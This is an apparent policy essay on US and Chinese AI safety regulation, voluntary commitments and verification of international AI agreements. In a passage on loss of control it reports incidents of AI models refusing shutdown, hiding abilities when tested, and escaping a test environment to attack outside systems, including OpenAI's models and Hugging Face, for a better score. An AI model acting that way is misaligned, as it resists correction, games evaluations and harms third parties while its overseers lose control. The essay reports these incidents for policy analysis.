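The US government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the resulting evaluation process as classified, focused on cyberattack and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department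 used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice.

Trump's position is unclear. On 24 September, hours before Xi spoke beside him at the White House, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Five days later, he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for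 their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

### Chinese rules

China began regulating earlier, to address a different concern. Its measures on generative AI, the country's first regulation specifically for these services, took effect on 15 August 2023 (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). They apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. In the test described by a 2024 technical document, the provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, draws a random sample of at least 1,000 and shows that at least 90 percent of the answers are acceptable. Most of the risks concern what the model might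 say, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or breaches of privacy.

Sheehan argues that regulators have since put the machinery they built to control information to other uses. Since September 2025 providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files. Mills reports that the CAC has punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking these rules. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation on emotional companions that bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued China's first policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

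China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on the same day as California's SB 53. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes the law's new clause on AI, which calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but gives frontier developers no specific duties. China still has no general AI law, though its government announced in 2023 that it would draft one and three groups of scholars have written model versions. In November 2026 officials spoke of legislation and of safety standards covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, found no timetable.

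China's clearest language about frontier risks is in non-binding guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The second edition added risks from open-source models and from AI's effects on jobs, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, while keeping the Communist Party's concern with content. The third, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that its development might outrun human control. It calls for research into principles that countries could agree on for handling catastrophic risks. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk to AI security, which an American safety framework is unlikely to do.

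Chinese companies and laboratories have gone further in some respects. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for serious threats. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use it. If a model passes a red line, its developer should halt its development or deployment until the risk has been reduced.

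DeepSeek drew on the second version of those red lines in a policy published on 3 December 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. A model weaker than the best open-weight model can be released under standard procedures. If it matches or beats that model, a company ethics committee must approve the release of its weights after a red-line analysis. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also show a safety margin below the red line. The company tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service, because the released weights do not include them.

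### The rules side by side

| | United States, binding: state laws | United States, voluntary: June order and September accord | China, binding: 2023 measures, labelling rules, Cybersecurity Law | China, voluntary: TC260 frameworks and company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Makers of top models (order), six companies (accord) | Public AI services in China, platforms that carry AI content, network operators | Developers, providers and users (TC260), companies that sign or write a policy |
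| **Risks named** | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Mainly cyberattack (order) | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy, unlabelled AI content, network security | Loss of control, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk, and in DeepSeek's policy chemical and biological hazards |
| **Testing before release** | By the developer, under its own published framework | Government access up to 30 days before release | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway opinion, mostly on content | By the company, with outside checks encouraged |
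| **Incident reporting** | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | No published duty | Illegal content, and serious network incidents, usually within 4 hours | Advice on emergency response |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million in California, and for a first violation in New York | None stated, but export controls can block a model | Correction, suspension or fines, up to 10 million yuan for the gravest network failures | None |

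The US and China are strict about different things. American states require companies to address catastrophic risks but leave the testing to them. China requires providers to pass an assessment before launch, but it mostly checks whether a chatbot will produce forbidden text. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) also contrasts voluntary federal cooperation in the US with mandatory filing in China. The closest match is between binding rules in American states and voluntary rules in China, so the common ground is much less secure than the shared vocabulary implies.

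China's oversight of AI safety could become firmer fairly quickly. *How the US and China Can Step Back*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes China's existing pre-launch review as "easily adaptable" to safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China could add questions about pathogens or escape from human control to a test that companies already have to pass. Good tests for these dangers are much harder to write than tests for forbidden content, but the agency would not need a new law to begin.

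### How rules converge without an agreement

The two countries already have similar rules for chatbots. Many American states regulate chatbots for minors, according to Caixin Global, and China restricts AI companions. Neither country needed a promise from the other, because a government gains nothing from exposing its own children to a harmful chatbot.

Borrowing is the best documented way for frontier AI rules to converge. Western companies were the first to publish frontier safety policies, which are safety plans for their most capable models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) shows how Beijing could fit such policies into its four-phase system for managing emergencies. It cites earlier research that found Chinese laboratories acknowledged these practices but had not adopted them systematically. DeepSeek now has such a policy, with red lines taken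 from a Chinese framework that was modelled on the Western policies.

American borrowing from Chinese rules is hard to find, and no American law or order on frontier AI appears to have taken its text from one. Sheehan notes that Chinese policymakers readily learn from American ideas and thinks Americans should likewise learn from China's system of registration and technical standards, though not from its control of speech. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds no coordination between the governments on regulation or enforcement. Researchers do compare the two countries' rules for frontier models, as members of the American-based Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University did at a meeting in March 2026.

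Companies that sell in several markets can also spread rules across borders, because following one set of procedures is cheaper than following two. This mostly can't happen directly between the United States and China, since China has not approved any American model for use there, as Tech Policy Press points out. But selling in Europe may lead American and Chinese companies to adopt similar rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European Union code of practice that names four "systemic risks": loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DeepSeek's policy uses the same term and covers nearly the same four areas. Perhaps DeepSeek wrote it with Europe in mind, but the Chinese framework behind its red lines covers similar ground, and neither ChinaTechNews nor Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management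 Policy* (2026) gives European law as the reason.

Common technical standards are at an earlier stage. On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator said that China and several other countries were drafting an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the month's AI news, reports the announcement but does not say whether the United States is taking part. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use international standards in their frameworks, so a standard written largely in Beijing could affect a company's practice in California. So far there is no known case of one standard shaping both countries' rules for frontier AI.

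China and the United States now use similar language about the danger of losing control of AI, but only China's seems to have come partly from the incidents of 2026. TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment to attack real outside systems for a better score. The last case closely resembles the July incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, although TC260 does not name a company. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that such incidents have intensified debate about both near-term hazards and existential risks, and that Chinese researchers and policymakers have acknowledged risks. In the United States, California wrote loss of control into its law in 2025, before the July incident, and no official text links the September accord to that incident.

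### A rival place to write the rules

China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. No major Western democracy joined. The organisation promises to close an "intelligence gap" for developing countries and will help spread Chinese technical standards among them, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. TC260 treats it as a natural place to align rules and standards across borders, but Kratsios has rejected anything resembling global governance.

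Lim (2026) explains in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. The new organisation gives it more than an equal say. If its members adopt Chinese testing methods while American allies follow European or American ones, companies will face two sets of rules that use the same words for different procedures. Pakistan, a founding member, has already warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

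### Similar wording, unequal enforcement

Critics of parallel rule-writing can point out that governments enforce rules very selectively. The punishments Chinese regulators have publicised under their AI rules concern labels and content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular industries. On frontier safety, Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, said in September that there was an urgent need for regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Asia Society says many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

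American enforcement is also largely untested. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to California's heaviest duties. A company might accept the fine to release a model a month early. According to Caixin Global, the White House also wants to limit state regulation, so the strongest American rules may not survive.

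Company policies have a different weakness. DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have already released, so a model that needs a red-line analysis today would go through standard procedures next year if another developer had published a more capable one. This makes some sense, since withholding a model achieves little when a criminal can download a better one. But if laboratories in both countries used this method, every risky release would lower the bar for the next, and rules could loosen in parallel with no treaty to set a minimum standard.

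Defenders can reply that companies have reasons other than fines to hold back. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, even though this made the model worse at hacking, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). None of these steps depended on a company in the other country doing the same. Liu still doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises once safety conflicts with profit. That doubt is reasonable, because the pauses were short and the companies chose their length.

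### What domestic rules leave out

Rules that protect the public do not necessarily restrain the government. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. China's 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they leave out military and intelligence systems. Each government could therefore enforce its own rules perfectly and still build AI for cyberattacks against the other.

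Sheehan does not claim that domestic rules would solve this problem. A defender could add that civilian safety work helps a little, because armies also want systems that obey orders and model weights that thieves cannot steal. But wanting reliable weapons does not give an army a reason to have fewer of them. Parallel rules offer much more against accidents and terrorism, which both governments want to prevent, than against deliberate military use, where each wants an advantage.

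The exclusion in the Chinese measures leaves a gap even in civilian safety. A model can cause harm before its developer offers it to anyone, as in the July accident, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. California also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In China, TC260's guidance covers research and development, but companies have to file only when they prepare to serve the public. Beijing could on its own extend the filing duty to the most capable unreleased models, which would probably do more for American safety than another joint statement.

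The rival's compliance is also hard to see. California keeps companies' incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, from 2027. The Trump administration has refused to release information on its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). China lists the services that have completed filing but does not give foreigners the test results. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for its most powerful models.

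Sheehan replies that governments do not need proof to benefit from parallel rules. A test that stops an American company from releasing a dangerous model protects Americans even if Beijing never hears of it. This argument is convincing for rules whose benefits at home outweigh their burdens. It fails for the more burdensome rules in the earlier example, which a government adopts only if it expects its rival to do the same. For those rules, each side needs to know whether the other's rule is real, and a well-informed conversation can show only that the other side's officials understand the problem.

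Open weights give outsiders some evidence of compliance, but stricter safety rules may reduce that evidence. Tech Policy Press reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, partly because its leaders fear that Americans could use them to attack Chinese networks. Similar suspicions about China contributed to Washington's use of export controls on American models in June. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, said in October that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open weights, but DeepSeek's policy would still keep some top models off download sites. If the policy works as intended, criminals will be able to misuse fewer dangerous models, but American testers will also have fewer Chinese frontier models to examine.

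## The case for verification before restraint

Reassuring steps and parallel rules become weak when restraint would require a government to give up a real advantage and its rival could cheat unseen. People who put verification first conclude that neither Washington nor Beijing will slow its most advanced AI work on the other's word, so the means of checking must come before restraint, with or without a treaty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only when a government has good reason to believe that its rival faces limits too. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which do not require trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a state taking precautions alone may weaken its own AI industry and still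 face terrorists who use another state's models.

Unlike reassurance, checks can restrain even an insincere rival. Suppose a government would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if its rival caught it and responded. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 3(1 − *d*) − 6*d* on average, which is positive only when *d* is below one third. Imperfect checks may therefore be enough to deter cheating, but they cost money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two powers, which they can sustain only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating.

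### Counting chips

Most proposals start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government that could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre would know how much computing power its rival was adding.

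Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, had found the buildings that house 15 percent of the total.

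*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method for checking a chip's location, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means that the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Nobody yet uses this to enforce export controls, though existing technology would allow it. The paper recommends using export controls to try out methods that later agreements could use. Beijing may not welcome that, since TC260's safety framework lists such controls as a risk.

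Chinese firms are also trying to make their own chips, which would not appear in Taiwanese sales records. To count those, Americans would need access to Chinese factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests inspections of chip factories or a continuous presence there, but either would require the host government's consent.

### Watching data centres

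Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, announced in 2022, achieves in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, three and a half times California's threshold for a frontier model. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts.

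A site this large is visible from space because it needs equipment to get rid of its heat. Even a 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that classified satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

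Electricity records offer another clue, since a data centre draws a high, steady load. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a foreign government needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. Governments can already use satellites without anyone's permission.

The table extends the example to smaller sites, showing how long each would take to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower limit of 10^24.

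| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 289 days | Unusual cooling equipment for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 289 days | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

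*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lower limit. Its draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10^24 operations. A site that looks like a supermarket from the air could break that ban within a month, so the draft also includes monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. Other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which is much easier to police by satellite but permits much more capable models.

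These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

### Finding out what a computation was for

The 140-megawatt site looks the same from outside whether or not its developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities. It may not even be training a model, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions.

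On-site inspectors could count the chips, compare their identifiers with a register and look for tampering. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspectors, among them a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. Governments have long experience of such visits. Wasil and colleagues point to an arms treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections to count specific hardware. But inspectors can't tell what a rack of chips computed last month by looking at it, so without better instruments they can be certain only about chips they have seen switched off.

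Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could learn more. The developer declares which code and data it used and keeps copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors rerun some randomly chosen stages and check whether they get the declared result. To protect the developer's secrets, they do this on a small cluster of computers that both sides have physically secured. Power sensors on the original chips give an estimate of all the work those chips did. If this is much more than the developer declared, the chips have also done undeclared work.

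If the sensors in the example were accurate to within 10 percent, the developer could hide 3.5 × 10^25 operations, enough for 35 training runs at the limit of 10^24. The method would detect a second frontier model of similar size but could easily miss a small one.

Security features built into the chips could log their activity more precisely, but a government would have to trust the manufacturer, which may be in the rival's country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster's chips as raw evidence of what it computed, without any processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would still have to work out what the evidence meant, and they would learn nothing from it about sites they did not know existed.

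Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. If the checks did work, inspectors could identify which model a site had produced and test it themselves, although the two governments would still have to trust the test results.

### People who report violations

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a hidden training run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent.

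A programme to protect and reward such people could start soon, and it could expose violations that satellites would not detect. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that its success depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Frightened workers may all stay silent, so the real chance that someone reports a violation could be far lower than in the example. California's law protects employees who warn American authorities, but an engineer who took the same warning to Beijing might be prosecuted for spying, as might a Chinese engineer who went to Washington. A programme between the two countries would therefore need a recipient that both had accepted in advance.

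Even a modest programme could help, because a cheating government will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose that route is a hidden data centre, which other methods have a 30 percent chance of finding. In the earlier example, cheating would still be worthwhile at those odds. Adding the 20 potential informants raises the chance of detection to 43 percent, which is enough to deter cheating.

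### How far checks can go without a treaty

Governments can use satellites and spies without an agreement. They could also pass similar laws that make cloud companies identify their customers and report suspicious use, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses financial oversight as a model for coordinating such rules without a formal treaty, but notes that it would not cover organisations that run their own chips. Inspections and sensors would need an agreement nearly as detailed as a treaty, even if it were not formally one. A government that let a rival's inspectors into its data centres would want to settle which rooms they could enter and what they could take away.

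On 23 September 2026, Amodei suggested an order for such steps to the UN Security Council. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He then wanted them to build systems for verifying each other's commitments and, after that, a global alert system, as Roytburg reports.

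Putting the ban before the checks departs from the strict view, but it is reasonable because few governments would admit to wanting what the ban forbids. The ban would still be among the hardest AI rules to verify. A laboratory could ask an existing model for help using a handful of chips, far too few for satellites or power meters to detect. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

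Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles Amodei's last step, without first agreeing on any way to check each other's commitments.

### Secrets, delay and efficient training

The most obvious objection to verification is that it is intrusive. An inspector who can confirm what a model learned may also be able to steal the model, and a list of data centres would help an enemy plan an attack. Baker and colleagues share these concerns and also worry that verification could concentrate power. They propose exempting small-scale computing, keeping sensitive data on secured machines and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

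One side can also open itself to inspection first, which lets it choose what to expose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check its safety practices and report incidents, much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They had begun work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

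This shows that a leading company can give outsiders access and still compete. It is much less convincing to Beijing, which has no evaluators of its own at Anthropic, and it gives Washington no evidence about Chinese laboratories. Roytburg also points out that extensive testing and verification suit well-funded companies such as Anthropic. The arrangement would be more persuasive internationally if Chinese experts took part or a Chinese developer made a similar offer.

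Verification methods may also take too long to develop. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge that governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even if they had to very soon, but find that the vast majority of methods require years of research first. In an emergency, governments would have to rely on cruder and more intrusive measures, such as permanent inspectors or switching chips off.

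Gan's model gives governments a reason to develop their checks before a pause begins. Chips keep improving and accumulating during a pause, so a cheater can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner and its rival has less time to respond. In the table, a hidden site of 10,000 chips takes 289 days to reach 10^26 operations. With chips twice as fast, it would take 145 days. In Gan's simulation, a pause with matched and verified safety research on both sides can last until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32. If governments waited for a pause before developing their checks, much of that time would be gone before the checks were ready.

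The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This answers the objection fairly well, because preparing these measures does not commit either government to restraint.

Efficient training is a harder problem. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model to a tenth, 10,000 chips could train it in 100 days, a job that once took 100,000 chips the same time. Developers may also learn to spread training across many small sites. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more buildings that look ordinary from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers monitoring the research itself. Inspectors could monitor the chips that researchers still need to test their ideas and the few people who can advance the frontier.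 As AI takes over more of the research, watching those people will reveal less.

Even excellent checks would not by themselves make a deal attractive. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while keeping chip export controls, which help preserve the American lead. Chinese negotiators could reasonably see his plan as a verified deal that keeps China behind.

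## The case against relying on talks, in Washington and in Beijing

Reassurance, similar rules and verification all depend on governments wanting some restraint, and in September 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to slow its AI industry. Roytburg reports that on the day Xi came to the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Trump had some reason to think so, because ten days earlier Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry had called the American debate about AI's dangers "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

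The two governments rejected a slowdown for opposite reasons. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In China, the same efforts looked like an attempt to protect the American lead. Either fear could be justified, depending on the terms. Suppose the best Chinese laboratory is six months behind the best American one. If both countries capped AI at today's American level, the Chinese laboratory would catch up in six months. If both instead halved their pace, reaching that level would take it twelve months. Sceptics in Washington can therefore object that a cap would let China catch up, while those in Beijing can object that an equal slowdown would prolong the American lead.

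### The American argument from the lead

Bessent negotiates with Beijing over AI, but he is also a prominent advocate of winning the race. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", he told a Breitbart event in September, as quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. There is a practical argument for his later claim that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country whose models are six months ahead can use them to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before its rival's models are good enough to exploit them. A promise from Beijing would not repair those weaknesses, and Beijing could withdraw it.

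Sceptics also argue that rules slow the side that obeys them. An American company that broke a promise to test its models would have to worry about employees, newspapers and courts, which are much less of a threat to a Chinese company that cheats with its government's approval. Suppose an American rule adds two months of testing to each generation of models while Chinese companies ignore theirs. If American developers wait for the tests to finish before starting their next model, a six-month lead disappears after three generations. If they keep working during the tests, each release comes two months late, and the lead falls to four months and stays there. Trump went further than this argument requires when he wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

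Sceptics can also point to China's record. In September 2015 Xi said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later stationed missiles there. During the same visit China also promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and Americans dispute how long it kept that promise. Neither promise concerned AI, but both were short public statements with no agreed way to check them, as were the AI statements of 2024 and 2026.

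Another worry is what Beijing would want in return for cooperation. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Because the same officials negotiate over tariffs and AI, China could offer more help with AI incidents in exchange for better chips. A president who wanted an achievement to announce might accept, and China would keep the chips even if the help later stopped. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) was similarly guarded about the May summit, predicting that future meetings would test commitments and limit risks but leave the core conflicts unresolved.

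The argument from the lead is weakest on accidents. OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face in July, so having the better models was no protection. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses some of it for testing and repairs. Amodei would do this by slowing frontier development. Trump wants the lead without the slowdown, which leaves less time for repairs than Bessent's argument suggests.

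### Why Beijing suspects American safety talk

The doubts in Beijing are mostly about why Americans want to discuss safety, and Chinese officials seldom object to dialogue itself. After the September summit Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, warned Americans against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI and said that the two countries needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador, told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Fudan University's assessment of the May summit called the long-term prospects "promising".

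*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state television, has cautioned that Americans might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. Amodei's September essay seemed to confirm the warning. He said that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, and also that the United States should slow China's progress by keeping its chip restrictions. The state-run Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper's tone was hostile, but Amodei had openly stated the aim it criticized.

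Some commentators in China were more confident. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls in any case and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Xi's request for looser controls is hard to reconcile with that confidence.

The suspicion extends beyond China. Roytburg reads Pakistan's warning to the Security Council about "denial of technology" as a complaint about American chip controls or about rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan belongs to China's new AI organisation, but any country that must import chips could make the same complaint.

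Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September on six principal risks, even as the government rejected American calls to slow down. One was a threat to the security of the political regime. This limits the common ground, since few American officials regard the survival of Communist Party rule as a safety goal.

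Openness is also riskier for the weaker side. The United States would lose little by describing its computing power, because its strength is well known. A Chinese developer that did the same might reveal where it gets its chips, which foreign data centres it rents and which shortages hurt it most. American officials could then block those chip supplies and rentals. Similarly, the Soviet Union had reason to reject President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each side photograph the other from the air, because secrecy hid how few long-range weapons it had. This argument applies mainly to hardware, since many Chinese developers already publish their models' weights.

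### Chips bought and chips rented

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for military and civilian frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American companies may not sell their most advanced chips to China, but with a licence they can sell the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

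A company can also train a model on rented chips, for example by sending its data and instructions over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia. Controls on physical shipments left much of this route open. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close it.

Under the rule, anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total score of 12 million on a standard measure of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach it. At the speed assumed earlier for data centres, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply. The rule therefore applies far below the scale at which companies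 train frontier models.

Data centres that already supply this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). These disclosures would give Washington a partial list of China's rented computing power without Beijing's agreement.

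The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The same two bodies run the AI dialogue, so Bessent's Treasury was offering China cooperation on AI incidents while drafting limits on the computing power that Chinese companies could rent.

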